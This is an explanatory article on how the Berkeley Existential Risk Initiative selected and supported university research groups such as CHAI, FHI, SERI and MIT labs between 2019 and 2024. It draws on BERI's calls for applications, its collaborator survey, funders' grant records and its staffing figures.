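# How the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative chose university groups to support, 2019–2024

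## What BERI does for university groups, and how the work began

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that gives free practical help to university researchers working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. BERI buys equipment, pays for software and travel, and hires people to work with research groups, mostly where the university would be too slow or could not do it at all. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017. Despite its name, it is not part of the University of California, Berkeley. According to BERI's *Transparency* page, it is an independent public charity, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code.

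BERI's mission is "to improve human civilization's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". Many kinds of charitable work would fit that mission, and BERI settled on helping university groups. From 2020 to 2023 it put out a yearly call for applications from research groups and individual academics. In the three years before the first call, it worked with groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. For most of that time it also ran a large grantmaking operation, which it has since given up.

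### The first three collaborations

BERI incorporated in February 2017 and started small. A volunteer executive director ran it with a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors, according to its grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving (BERI, 2017). The director was also a full-time AI safety researcher and wanted to spend at most one day a week on BERI. BERI had roughly $50,000 available, including pledges and a $5,000 loan due for repayment that year.

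Its first collaborator was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. CHAI (2020) dates its founding to 2016 and has its headquarters at UC Berkeley, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. BERI's first jobs for CHAI were small. CHAI was arranging its first conference at short notice and outside working hours, when university staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer while the centre hired its own contractor through the university. Smitha Milli, an incoming PhD student, had built and managed the website until then. She told BERI that its developer usually finished a request the same day and let her focus more on research. BERI picked these testimonials for a funding application, so they are poor evidence of how well the service worked in general, but they show the kind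 of need BERI was meeting.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, came next. By the time of the 2017 proposal, BERI was developing a few small projects with FHI, and FHI's director of research, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, hoped that Oxford would benefit as BERI grew. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, was funded in part by a grant for Oxford research on the global politics of AI. It thanks BERI for "research support" in its acknowledgments but does not specify what BERI did.

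The third was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose *About us* page describes it as a community of academics, technologists and policymakers from many disciplines. The 2017 proposal does not mention Cambridge, so this collaboration probably started later. By May 2020 BERI was naming Cambridge alongside Berkeley and Oxford, and said its support for groups at the three universities exceeded $1 million. BERI's *Mission* (2021) page named all three centres as collaborators.

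In 2017, researchers approached BERI with tasks they wanted done, as it had no application round. The executive director, consulting advisers, vetted each task for "impact and replaceability", meaning how much good it would do and whether someone else would do it anyway. BERI worked only on AI safety at first because that was the field its leaders knew. It expected further work to come from CHAI or from other researchers in its network, so who got help depended a good deal on who already knew BERI.

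Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 in July 2017, the full amount of its main request. BERI had budgeted $162,490 for eighteen months of core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. It had also asked for a possible $245,810 more to give those contractors extra work with CHAI or others, but the grant did not include this.

### How the help works

A university has purchasing rules, approved suppliers and hiring procedures, and a researcher who needs something unusual or urgent can get stuck in them. That was the funder's reason for the 2017 award. In the notice for the grant, Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, its staff wrote that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI's way round the problem goes roughly like this:

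1. A researcher needs something. Sawyer Bernath (2022), in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, gave examples from the time when he was running BERI: a copy editor, a software engineer, a monthly software subscription, a research assistant for one month at two days' notice.
2. The university's own route is slow or closed. The university may not deal with the supplier, for instance, or the contractor may live in another country.
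3. The researcher asks BERI, and the two discuss whether BERI can do it.
4. BERI places the order, pays the bill or signs the contract itself. The group gets the equipment or the person, and BERI does the paperwork.

Much of this help is mundane. *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)* offered successful applicants services that included food and an Uber account for easy travel (Bernath, 2022). A year later, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* described the help as things "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels" (Cooper, 2023). Collaborators who answered a January 2022 survey by BERI reported both difficult cases, where BERI only saved time, and impossible ones, where the project depended on it.

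BERI planned from the start to improve researchers' morale. In 2017 it proposed to eventually offer almost any amenity that a company might give its staff, including office snacks and ergonomic desks, and hoped researchers would feel that someone was going out of their way for them. Bernath gave a similar reason five years later, saying that people lose heart when a task they care about is held up by administration.

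None of these services is specific to existential risk. In 2022 Bernath asked whether researchers in the field face more bureaucracy than those who study global poverty or animal welfare, perhaps because their projects are stranger, but he thought it unlikely. Peter Wildeford replied with a different explanation for BERI's niche, suggesting that within the effective altruism movement, much more of the work on the long-run future happens at universities. If they are right, a chemist or a historian could use BERI just as well, and BERI serves its field only because it chooses to help researchers there.

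BERI knew how much depended on its choice of groups. It told Open Philanthropy that it would treat satisfied collaborators as a sign of success "to the extent that we trust our choice of collaborators". A group could be happy with its new software engineer and still do research of little value, so satisfaction alone could not show whether the money was well spent. BERI planned to record every request it received and its reasons for accepting or refusing, but to share those records only with funders, in confidence. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about the early decisions. In later years BERI said it vetted collaborators by looking at their mission and whether that mission fitted its own. This approach puts more weight on the initial decision to take on a group than the task-by-task check of 2017 did.

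### The engineers at CHAI

The best-documented case is the hiring of machine-learning engineers for CHAI. BERI argued in 2017 that members of a research group have little reason to do much of the useful software work, because young academics advance by publishing and this work often leads to no publication. A contractor who hopes to work in industry, where employers value finished products, may be glad to have it on a CV. BERI therefore put a machine-learning engineer at the top of the list of people it wanted to hire for CHAI, above an event coordinator, a typesetter and an illustrator. The engineer would release CHAI's software as open source, reproduce published results in a form CHAI could use, implement theoretical algorithms and measure which of them worked better.

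BERI also thought it could hire for such a post better than a university could. Its policy was to try people out on small projects, typically for two months, before offering them anything that needed much training or supervision, and its budget allowed for several trials per role. However, BERI could not promise a contractor a year of work unless it already had a year of funding, so a plan like this needed a donor first.

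The donor was again Open Philanthropy. In January 2019, the date in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* grant record, it recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine-learning research engineers, temporarily or permanently, to work only on the collaboration with CHAI. After talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy had come to believe that CHAI "could make more progress with more engineering support". In November 2019 it recommended another $705,000 over two years, for one more year of machine-learning researchers on BERI's payroll and two years of other support for CHAI. The published grant notices don't give how many people BERI hired or what they built, so the case is much better evidence of how the arrangement worked than of what CHAI got out of it.

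Open Philanthropy later granted BERI $1,126,160 to help set up a computing cluster for CHAI's own use, buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator. Bernath (2022) explained in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* that the people BERI hires for such work within a particular research group are separate from its core staff, which runs the charity and was very small for a long time.

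CHAI also received support through cash grants to the university. These differ from grants to BERI, which keeps the budget and provides the group with services. In the same month as the $705,000, Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 over two years to UC Berkeley for research by CHAI's graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* grant record. (Good Ventures is the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.) Open Philanthropy probably split its support because the university has established procedures for paying students and postdocs, whereas the university rules that made BERI useful would hinder hiring an engineer at short notice.

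Fiscal sponsorship is a different arrangement. TSNE's *Fiscal Sponsorship FAQs* defines a fiscal sponsor as the legal and financial umbrella for a project that has no charitable status of its own. The sponsor can accept donations and grants that only a registered charity may receive. CHAI did not need a fiscal sponsor, because it belonged to a university that could take grants in its own name. BERI supplied what the university could not easily supply, without changing CHAI's legal position. BERI has since taken on fiscally sponsored projects as well, which it now lists separately from its university collaborations.

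### 2019 and early 2020

For its first two years BERI also made grants, which involved more money than its other work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on existential risk, gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. His gift was about twelve times as large as the Open Philanthropy grant that had launched the work with CHAI.

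In August 2019 Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, shared BERI's announcement that other teams would take over its part in Tallinn's grants to charitable organisations. Critch, who had been central to making those grants, would oversee the handover and probably continue advising Tallinn independently. BERI kept its small grants to individuals within particular collaborations, and left open whether it would run another public competition for individuals like its autumn 2018 one.

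The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's programme, money that had originally come from Tallinn. By early 2020 the fund had taken over most of BERI's grantmaking and was opening its second grant round, according to the forum post *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March*. It later funded BERI.

BERI's leadership changed over the same months. Bernath joined in 2019; he wrote in July 2022 that BERI had hired him three years earlier. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, he has run BERI since 2020; the entry cites a February 2020 notice of board and staff changes. His biography at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Sawyer Bernath*, lists him as executive director from 2019 to 2024. Most likely, he took charge around the time of the February notice, and the biography counts from his arrival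 in 2019.

Around then, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support for BERI, "intended to help BERI establish new collaborations". The notice has no date, but when Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $100,000 in general support, its staff referred to "our January 2020 support", which is almost certainly this grant. The earlier awards had been mainly for CHAI, and BERI could not spend money for an engineer there on other groups. To work with more universities, it needed general support, which can pay for the staff time it takes to find a new group, assess it and start helping it.

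BERI does not seem to have used a public call to find those new groups in 2019. The EA Forum's dated list of posts about BERI has none from that year, and the earliest call in it is from 6 May 2020. The list could be missing a notice that appeared only on BERI's website. But BERI described the May 2020 call as expanding its services to a wider set of university groups, which fits a first call.

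## The yearly calls and how applicants were chosen, 2020–2023

BERI published its first public call on 6 May 2020, about four months after the Open Philanthropy grant for finding new collaborations. *BERI seeking new collaborators* (Bernath, 2020) invited applications from university groups and individual researchers working on "long-termist" projects, meaning those aimed at improving the long-run future. Groups could now apply without knowing someone at BERI, which had mostly been necessary before.

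The notice was only a few paragraphs long. Bernath did not list the services on offer. He also set no deadline, so BERI may have been taking applications as they arrived. He mentioned the pandemic, which had closed many campuses that spring, and said BERI was ready to help people "try out new ways of getting things done".

The next three calls were more like a competition. Each had a closing date 40 to 52 days after the call appeared, and in 2021 and 2022 Bernath wrote of "winning applicants".

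| Call | Deadline | Who could apply | What BERI offered | Support given so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2020 | None given | University groups and individual researchers working on longtermist projects | Free services, not itemised | Over $1 million |
| 29 April 2021 | 20 June | As in 2020 | Equipment, food, software, an Uber account, hiring of experts | Over $2 million |
| 17 May 2022 | 26 June | As in 2020 | As in 2021 | Over $4 million |
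| 14 July 2023 | 31 August | University research groups and individual academics whose research "aligns with BERI's mission" | As in 2021 | Over $6 million |

The amounts in the last column are running totals since 2017. BERI took three years to pass its first million, then added roughly two million between the 2021 and 2022 calls and about two million more by the 2023 call. The totals include groups that BERI was already helping before 2020, so they don't show how much went to groups it found through the calls. One expensive project for an old collaborator, such as CHAI's computing cluster, could account for much of the increase.

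### From "longtermist" to "BERI's mission"

Bernath reused most of the 2021 text in his 2022 call and added links to BERI's latest annual report and a survey of its collaborators. Elizabeth Cooper, BERI's new deputy director, and Bernath wrote the 2023 call, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*. They dropped the word "longtermist" and asked for academics whose research fitted BERI's mission.

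The change hardly affected which projects were formally eligible. BERI's mission was still to improve civilisation's long-term prospects, and a project with that aim is longtermist by any ordinary definition. The change probably mattered more to researchers who were unsure whether they were invited to apply. Someone who studies pandemics or AI safety may never have called their work longtermist, but could easily recognise it in BERI's mission.

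Some evidence suggests that BERI was changing its label more than its work. In 2022 Bernath described the $4 million of past support as having gone to "longtermist projects". A year later he and Cooper described the $6 million as support for "a variety of projects". Most of that $6 million was the same money, spent on the same projects. Neither of them gave a reason for the new wording in the call, and the addition of a co-author may be enough to explain it.

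The new wording is consistent with what Bernath had said about BERI's relationship to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Asked whether BERI was aligned with the movement, he replied that it did not explicitly identify that way, though he would not argue with anyone who said it was. BERI had shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism for a year and advertised jobs through the movement's channels, and several of its staff, including Bernath, personally identified with the movement. But BERI did not require its collaborators to do so, and Bernath worried that adopting the label would make researchers outside the movement less inclined to get in touch.

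The calls may have worked against this, because BERI posted all four on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where people who already knew the movement were most likely to see them. BERI asked readers to pass the news on and may have advertised elsewhere. An open call on the forum still reached many more people than BERI's own contacts, but a biologist with no links to the movement would probably have heard about it second-hand, if at all.

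### What BERI looked for

In its calls, BERI required applicants to be affiliated with a university. Their work also had to be longtermist or, from 2023, to fit BERI's mission. BERI vetted its collaborators for that fit.

Both conditions are broad. Much university research could plausibly improve civilisation's long-term prospects, including most work on vaccines, nuclear weapons or climate change. Unless BERI accepted every applicant who qualified, it must have had some further way of choosing among them. It did not state in any of the four calls who made the decisions, how it scored applications or what share it accepted.

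The calls contain no rule favoring the groups that most needed BERI's help, though such a preference would make sense given what BERI offered. A small group that could not get a contractor paid might gain a lot, while a group with a generous budget and a quick, flexible finance office would have little use for BERI, however good its research. In 2017 BERI applied a test of "impact and replaceability" to individual tasks. It could have applied the same test to whole groups, but the calls don't show whether it did.

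BERI told successful applicants that they would be "eligible" for its services. They did not receive a set sum of money, and they still had to make particular requests. BERI therefore decided first whether to admit a group and then whether to grant each of its requests. This made the first decision somewhat less risky, because BERI would spend very little on a group that turned out to need very little. A grantmaker that picks the wrong group has usually already paid it.

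### Who decided

BERI had one core staff member during the first three calls. In July 2022, Bernath advertised for a deputy director, which he called BERI's first core hire since his own. A second person joined in 2023, and Cooper wrote in *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions* (2024) that the full-time core staff had gone from "a solo effort to a team of two".

Bernath must therefore have handled most of the applications in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and his judgement probably counted for more than anyone else's. He may have had help from BERI's advisers or its board, on which he sat with Andrew Critch. It is not clear from the calls whether the board approved each new collaborator. Cooper had been in the job for about three months when the 2023 call appeared under her name and Bernath's, so she very likely took part in that year's selection.

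BERI's small staff also limited how many groups it could take on. In *BERI is Hiring* (2024), Cooper reported that direct support of the university collaborations had taken 35% of her time over the previous twelve months, more than anything else. This support included check-in calls, hiring rounds, purchases and payments. She spent another 23% of her time on general management and 15% on finance. About half of BERI's work was unplanned, including new requests from collaborators. Each group BERI admitted could keep making requests, and one or two people had to handle them.

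Cooper did not list the selection of collaborators separately. She may have counted it under direct support, general management, or the 14% she assigned to everything else. Her figures cover roughly October 2023 to October 2024, so they would miss any work on the 2023 applications that BERI finished soon after the August deadline. Still, if choosing groups had been a major part of the job, she would probably have mentioned it in a description meant for potential applicants for the job.

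Money also limited the number of places. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI $70,000 to enlarge its 2024 cohort, which BERI would not have needed if it could already afford every group it wanted. Some applicants may therefore have been rejected because of BERI's budget that year rather than any weakness in their research.

### The trial stage

The 2023 call was the first to invite "trial collaborators", but the word "trial" appears only in its title. Cooper and Bernath offered the same kinds of help as in earlier years. They did not explain how long a trial would last, how much BERI would spend on each group or what a group had to do to stay on afterwards.

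The reasoning behind BERI's 2017 policy of trying out contractors on small projects also applies to research groups. An application can show whether a group's work fits BERI's mission, but it is a poor guide to how often the group will ask for help or whether BERI can provide what it wants. A few months of working together would answer both questions. There is no evidence that BERI gave groups the two-month trial typical for contractors, and a university project would often need longer.

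A trial also makes it easier for BERI to accept a group it is unsure about, if it can end the arrangement without much awkwardness. This fits with 2023, when BERI took on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year. But BERI also had a second staff member that year, which could explain the growth without any change in its standards.

Groups admitted before 2023 did not have a permanent place. Bernath did not promise one in any of the earlier calls, and at least one team had lost BERI's support by January 2022, according to a complaint in BERI's survey that month.

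### What collaborators thought of the help

BERI's survey went to 58 people, with at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time. Twenty-eight replied, all anonymously. BERI asked them to think about the projects it had helped with and estimate what would have happened to those projects otherwise. Averaging the answers, it reported that:

- 35% of the projects would not have happened without BERI
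- 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the researcher's time or effort
- 1% became slower or more difficult because BERI was involved.

Going by the first two figures, BERI apparently made little difference to about a tenth of projects. The 35% is the most impressive number, because it covers work that depended on BERI entirely. For most projects, though, BERI provided speed and convenience, which can help a busy researcher a lot but are a smaller benefit than making a project possible.

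The 1% average comes from a single answer. Of the 23 people who responded to that question, 22 put zero and one put 20%, which gives an average of 0.87%, rounded to 1%. Even if the five people who skipped the question had all answered 20%, the average would have been only about 4%.

A bigger problem is who received the survey. BERI deliberately favoured people it had helped recently. Of the 58 recipients, it had helped 47 in 2021, and it added some others who had worked with it especially closely before then. A researcher who had tried BERI once, found it useless and never come back was therefore less likely to receive the survey. Thirty recipients did not reply, and they may have been less enthusiastic than those who did. Because BERI was surveying collaborators, the results also don't cover the applicants it had turned down, some of whom might have benefited more.

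BERI itself pointed out that the averages are flawed because they treat everyone as having had the same number of projects. Suppose one researcher had a single project that could not have gone ahead without BERI, and another had nineteen that would all have gone ahead anyway. Their answers of 100% and 0% would average 50%, although only one project in twenty had depended on BERI. The real figure could be higher or lower than 35%, depending on whether the people with the most projects were also the most dependent on BERI.

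Even in a perfectly representative sample, respondents would have had to guess what would have happened to their projects without BERI, and people who have just received free help may overestimate how much it mattered. Anonymity reduces the pressure to be polite but does not make the guess easier. It's also unclear what respondents counted as a project, which could have been anything from buying software to employing a research assistant for a year.

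The written comments were positive. One person doubted that they could have set up their organisation without BERI, and others praised its speed and how little paperwork it required. Of the ten comments on what people liked, five singled out their contact at BERI, whose name BERI removed. BERI had a core staff of one, so the contact was probably Bernath in most cases. If so, the satisfaction BERI reported was partly with him, and new groups could not count on the same service as BERI supported more of them.

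In the July 2022 job advert, Bernath summarized the survey as "people like BERI". Applicants could reasonably take the results as a sign that BERI was pleasant and useful to work with. The results are much weaker evidence of how well BERI chose, because BERI did not ask how good the research was.

Four respondents commented on what they disliked. One had no complaints, and another wished there were more of BERI. A third found BERI's advice good about 90% of the time but thought it would sometimes have been better to follow their own intuition. The most serious complaint came from someone whose team no longer qualified for BERI's help after they left an organisation. They had to move their operations elsewhere and wrote that keeping BERI's support for longer would have been "really useful".

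This suggests that eligibility belonged to the group, so a researcher who left did not keep it. BERI removed the organisation's name, so the reason for the decision is uncertain. If the team had left university research, it no longer met the requirement to be affiliated with a university. If it had only moved to another university, it could presumably have applied again at the next call, though that might have been months away.

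## The groups supported and how the list changed, 2020–2026

BERI had 14 university collaborations when it ran its survey in January 2022. By that July it was working with 22 groups, and in January 2024 it reported 37. The newer collaborators included biosecurity researchers at MIT, a fellowship programme at Stanford and a China policy group at Oxford.

Matching groups to calls is harder. BERI says its annual reports for 2020 to 2023 summarise all of its activities, so they are the best place to start for a full list of groups in a particular year. Funders' grant notices also name many of the groups, but a grant shows only that BERI was helping a group or was about to, not that the group came through a call. A professor might have applied in the ordinary way, known Bernath already, or found a donor and then turned to BERI to spend the money. In several cases, though, the date of a grant rules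 out some of the calls.

### Collaborators after 2019

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a summer research fellowship, and in March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for BERI to pay the fellows' stipends. BERI did not open its second call until 29 April, so if it chose SERI through a call at all, it was probably the one in May 2020.

SERI also became one of the more expensive collaborators. Jaan Tallinn gave $333,000 for it in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2021, according to *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's grants database. In June 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended another $400,000 for the summer fellowships, which brought the total to $943,000 in about a year and a half. BERI said in May 2022 that it had given $4 million in support since 2017. The SERI grants equal almost a quarter of that, but some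 of the money was probably still unspent by then, so the true share was lower.

Kevin Esvelt's Sculpting Evolution group at the MIT Media Lab works on genetically engineering wild organisms and preventing engineered pandemics. In March 2022, two months before the third call, Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for BERI to support the group. The group could therefore have joined through the 2020 or 2021 call, or without a call.

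Samuel Bowman's project at New York University fits BERI's original field more closely. The project was meant to produce a dataset and accompanying methods for research on aligning language models, which means getting them to behave as people intend. The grant dates from June 2022, and the third call was still open for most of that month. BERI would hardly have had time to pick Bowman from that year's applicants, so it most likely chose the project some other way.

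Anca Dragan's lab at Berkeley got money for a retreat to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The retreat may have been a single event, and BERI's help with it doesn't necessarily mean that BERI admitted the lab as a collaborator. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, which studies how AI systems learn what people value, received a grant through BERI in September 2024. The group could have been admitted through the 2023 call, but the grant's date alone doesn't prove it.

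For some other groups, the best evidence is BERI's own website. An older version of its homepage linked to David Krueger's AI safety lab, then at Cambridge, and to the Oxford China Policy Lab, alongside CHAI, FHI and CSER. It also linked to MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research. MATS is not a university research group, but it began as a SERI project, which may explain how it came to work with BERI. BERI was also involved in a 2021 project at Teesside University. None of this shows when each group joined or whether it answered a call.

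### General and earmarked money

BERI could spend its general funds on whichever groups it chose. Donors earmarked other money for particular groups or projects, as Open Philanthropy had done for CHAI's engineers. These are some of the later earmarked grants:

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, via the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Longterm Wiki) | $333,000 | General support for the SERI collaboration |
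| March 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $210,000 | Stipends for SERI summer fellows |
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Esvelt's group at MIT |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | SERI summer fellowships |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $40,000 over three years | Bowman's project at NYU |
| After November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $35,000 | Retreat for Dragan's lab |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $713,000 | AI risk-management frameworks and standards |
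| September 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $30,000 over three years | Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT |

Open Philanthropy's seven grants in the table total $1,528,000. It gave $320,000 for BERI's general work, made up of the $150,000 for finding new collaborators, $100,000 of general support in 2022, and $70,000 for the university programme in October 2023. The earmarked money was nearly five times the general money, even without the grants for CHAI. The real gap may be wider, because Open Philanthropy mentioned earlier support for several of the same projects.

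When a donor earmarks a grant for a group, the donor has also judged the group worth supporting and has usually settled how much BERI will spend on it. BERI can still refuse the work, but it has less reason to be selective because the group costs its general budget little. A small lab without a donor has to compete for general funds.

The largest grant in the table funded work on a topic rather than a named lab. Open Philanthropy recommended $713,000 for BERI to support the development of frameworks for managing AI risks and the analysis of AI standards, and made a separate grant for related work to UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. It had similarly split its support for CHAI between BERI and the university.

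According to the EA Forum's wiki entry on BERI, by July 2022 Tallinn had given BERI more than $7 million, Open Philanthropy more than $3.3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million, and all other donors about $5 million. Much of Tallinn's total was for the grants programme that BERI had since given up, so he was probably less important to the university work than these figures suggest.

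The grant most closely tied to the calls is the $70,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in October 2023 to enlarge the 2024 cohort. Applications to the 2023 call, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, closed on 31 August, so BERI would have been deciding how many applicants it could afford to support at about the time of the grant. The 2024 cohort was therefore most likely the trial collaborators from that call.

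Hadfield-Menell's grant came to $10,000 a year. If a typical new group cost BERI about that much, $70,000 would have covered seven extra groups for a year. But a group that only wanted software would have cost far less, and one that wanted a full-time engineer would have cost more than $70,000.

### From 14 groups to 37

According to its totals, BERI added eight groups in the first half of 2022. The third call closed on 26 June, so unless BERI chose very quickly, some of the eight must have joined between calls. That fits the grants for Bowman and perhaps Esvelt, and suggests that BERI also chose groups outside its calls.

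BERI admitted twice as many groups in 2023 as in any earlier year, which suggests that at least one group left after July 2022. If BERI gained eight groups in the first half of 2022, it must have admitted at least eight that year, and so at least 16 in 2023. Adding 16 to the 22 groups of July 2022 gives 38, but BERI reported 37. If BERI also admitted groups in late 2022, more than one must have left. The difference of one group could instead come from a change in how BERI counted, or from rounding in the "twice" figure.

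Supporting 37 groups was a lot of work for a core staff of two. In *BERI is Hiring* in October 2024, Cooper reported spending 35% of her time on direct support, or about 700 hours of a 2,000-hour working year. Split equally, that is about 19 hours per group per year. One hiring round could easily use up most of that.

Cooper's account of her working day suggests that most of the help came in short stretches. She had logged 80 time entries in the previous two weeks, the longest for two and a half hours, and rarely spent more than half a day on a single project. Nineteen hours a year could be enough for a group that needed an invoice paid, but a group trying to set up a new programme would need much more, which would probably have left less time for groups that asked for less.

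The calculation leaves out Bernath, who also supported groups for at least part of that year, and the staff whom BERI employed inside particular groups, who may have given a single lab more hours than Cooper could give all 37 together. Some of the time she logged as finance, such as approving credit-card charges, must also have been for collaborators. The figure of 37 is from January 2024, and the number of groups may have changed by October. Nineteen hours is therefore a rough measure of one person's attention, and a group could have received much more help than that.

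### After the 2023 call

There is no sign that BERI's list got shorter after such a large intake, even though the newcomers' trial status gave it an easy way to cut back. In 2026 Cooper, who posts on the EA Forum as elizabethcooper and is now BERI's executive director, wrote that BERI was supporting more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries.

BERI does not seem to have held a public call in 2024. It had posted all four earlier calls on the forum, but the forum's list of posts about BERI, which runs to early 2025, includes no call for 2024. BERI could have advertised one only on its website or by email. If it did skip the year, the large intake of 2023 and a change of director are plausible reasons, but BERI gave no explanation on the forum.

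Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, one of BERI's original collaborators, in April 2024. The university's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and later decided not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. BERI could help a group get around slow purchasing and hiring, but it could not keep the group going once its university no longer wanted to house it. It's unclear how much BERI was still doing for the institute by the time it closed.

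In its forum posts, BERI doesn't identify any trial collaborator it declined to keep, or any group it dropped because of money, staff time or a change of policy. It does discuss two events that might have led to cuts.

The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given BERI $100,000 by July 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and that day Bernath, who posts as sawyer, asked on the forum when grantees ought to return such grants voluntarily. In February 2024 BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. It shared the news partly because other grantees might also face clawbacks, which are legal demands to give back money a bankrupt company paid out.

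Returning the $100,000 probably left BERI with less to spend than it had hoped for in mid-2022, without forcing it to drop any groups. The sum was larger than the grant that enlarged the 2024 cohort, so losing it could in principle have left several groups without places. But BERI had more than a year's warning and may have set the money aside, and in the month before the FTX announcement it reported its largest intake ever.

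The other event was Bernath's departure as executive director in 2024. His biography, *Sawyer Bernath*, lists him as operations director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and he remains on BERI's board as its secretary. Cooper advertised for a new deputy that October. BERI had a core staff of two, so losing the person who had handled most of the early admissions could well have slowed new ones. There is no evidence that Cooper changed the criteria or ended collaborations Bernath had started.

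BERI published little in this period, when the trial collaborators of 2023 would have come up for renewal. In July 2025 the newest annual report on its transparency page was still for 2023, and when BERI launched a new website in 2026, Cooper described the accompanying blog post as its first in nearly two years. Her time records may help explain the lack of publications. External communications took 8% of her time in the year to October 2024, and even a short post often went through three or four rounds of editing.

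### BERI in 2026

On an earlier version of its homepage, BERI described working with university research groups as its "primary focus". On the new one, it offers "university collaborations and fiscally sponsored projects" and describes its field as research, policy work and education. A project can now get BERI's help with finance, staff and legal compliance without being tied to a university. In the 2022 survey, one person complained that a team had lost its support after leaving an organisation. Today, that team might have been able to stay on as a sponsored project.

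Fiscal sponsorship also makes the newer totals hard to compare with the old ones. The January 2024 total was 37 university groups, but Cooper's total is 115 "collaborations", which may include sponsored projects. A single lab could also account for more than one collaboration. The number of university groups has probably grown since 2024, but it may not have tripled.

The homepage also gives a cumulative total of "150+" groups and projects supported, including those BERI no longer helps. If Cooper's 115 are all active, roughly 35 collaborations have ended since 2017, many of which may have been projects that finished. But elsewhere on the same page BERI wrote that it had "supported over 115" groups and projects, which sounds like another running total. In some copies of that paragraph the number is 105. BERI probably updated some parts of its site and not others, so the estimate of 35 is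 very rough.

The sums of money have grown too. Cooper wrote that BERI "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025", more than the roughly $6 million in support it had reported for its first six years. She didn't specify whether BERI received these grants or paid them out, and much of the money may have been for sponsored projects. BERI has spent more than $33 million on programmes since 2017, but that total also covers work outside its university programme and presumably includes the grants it made with Tallinn's money.

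Staff time is still short. If one deputy director again had 700 hours a year for direct support, 115 collaborations would get about six hours each. To match the 2024 figure of 19 hours per collaboration, BERI would need nearly 2,200 hours, or three deputies dividing their time as Cooper did. In 2026 Cooper was advertising for one deputy, at $110,000 to $150,000 a year. She said the job covered what would be five or six roles at a larger organisation, and she expected whoever took it to run BERI eventually.

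Cooper was also hiring for a collaborator, the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton. Its head, Jaime Fernández Fisac, wanted a research assistant for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour, or $9,100 to $13,000 for the first six months. Cooper strongly expected to extend the contract after that if someone could raise the money.
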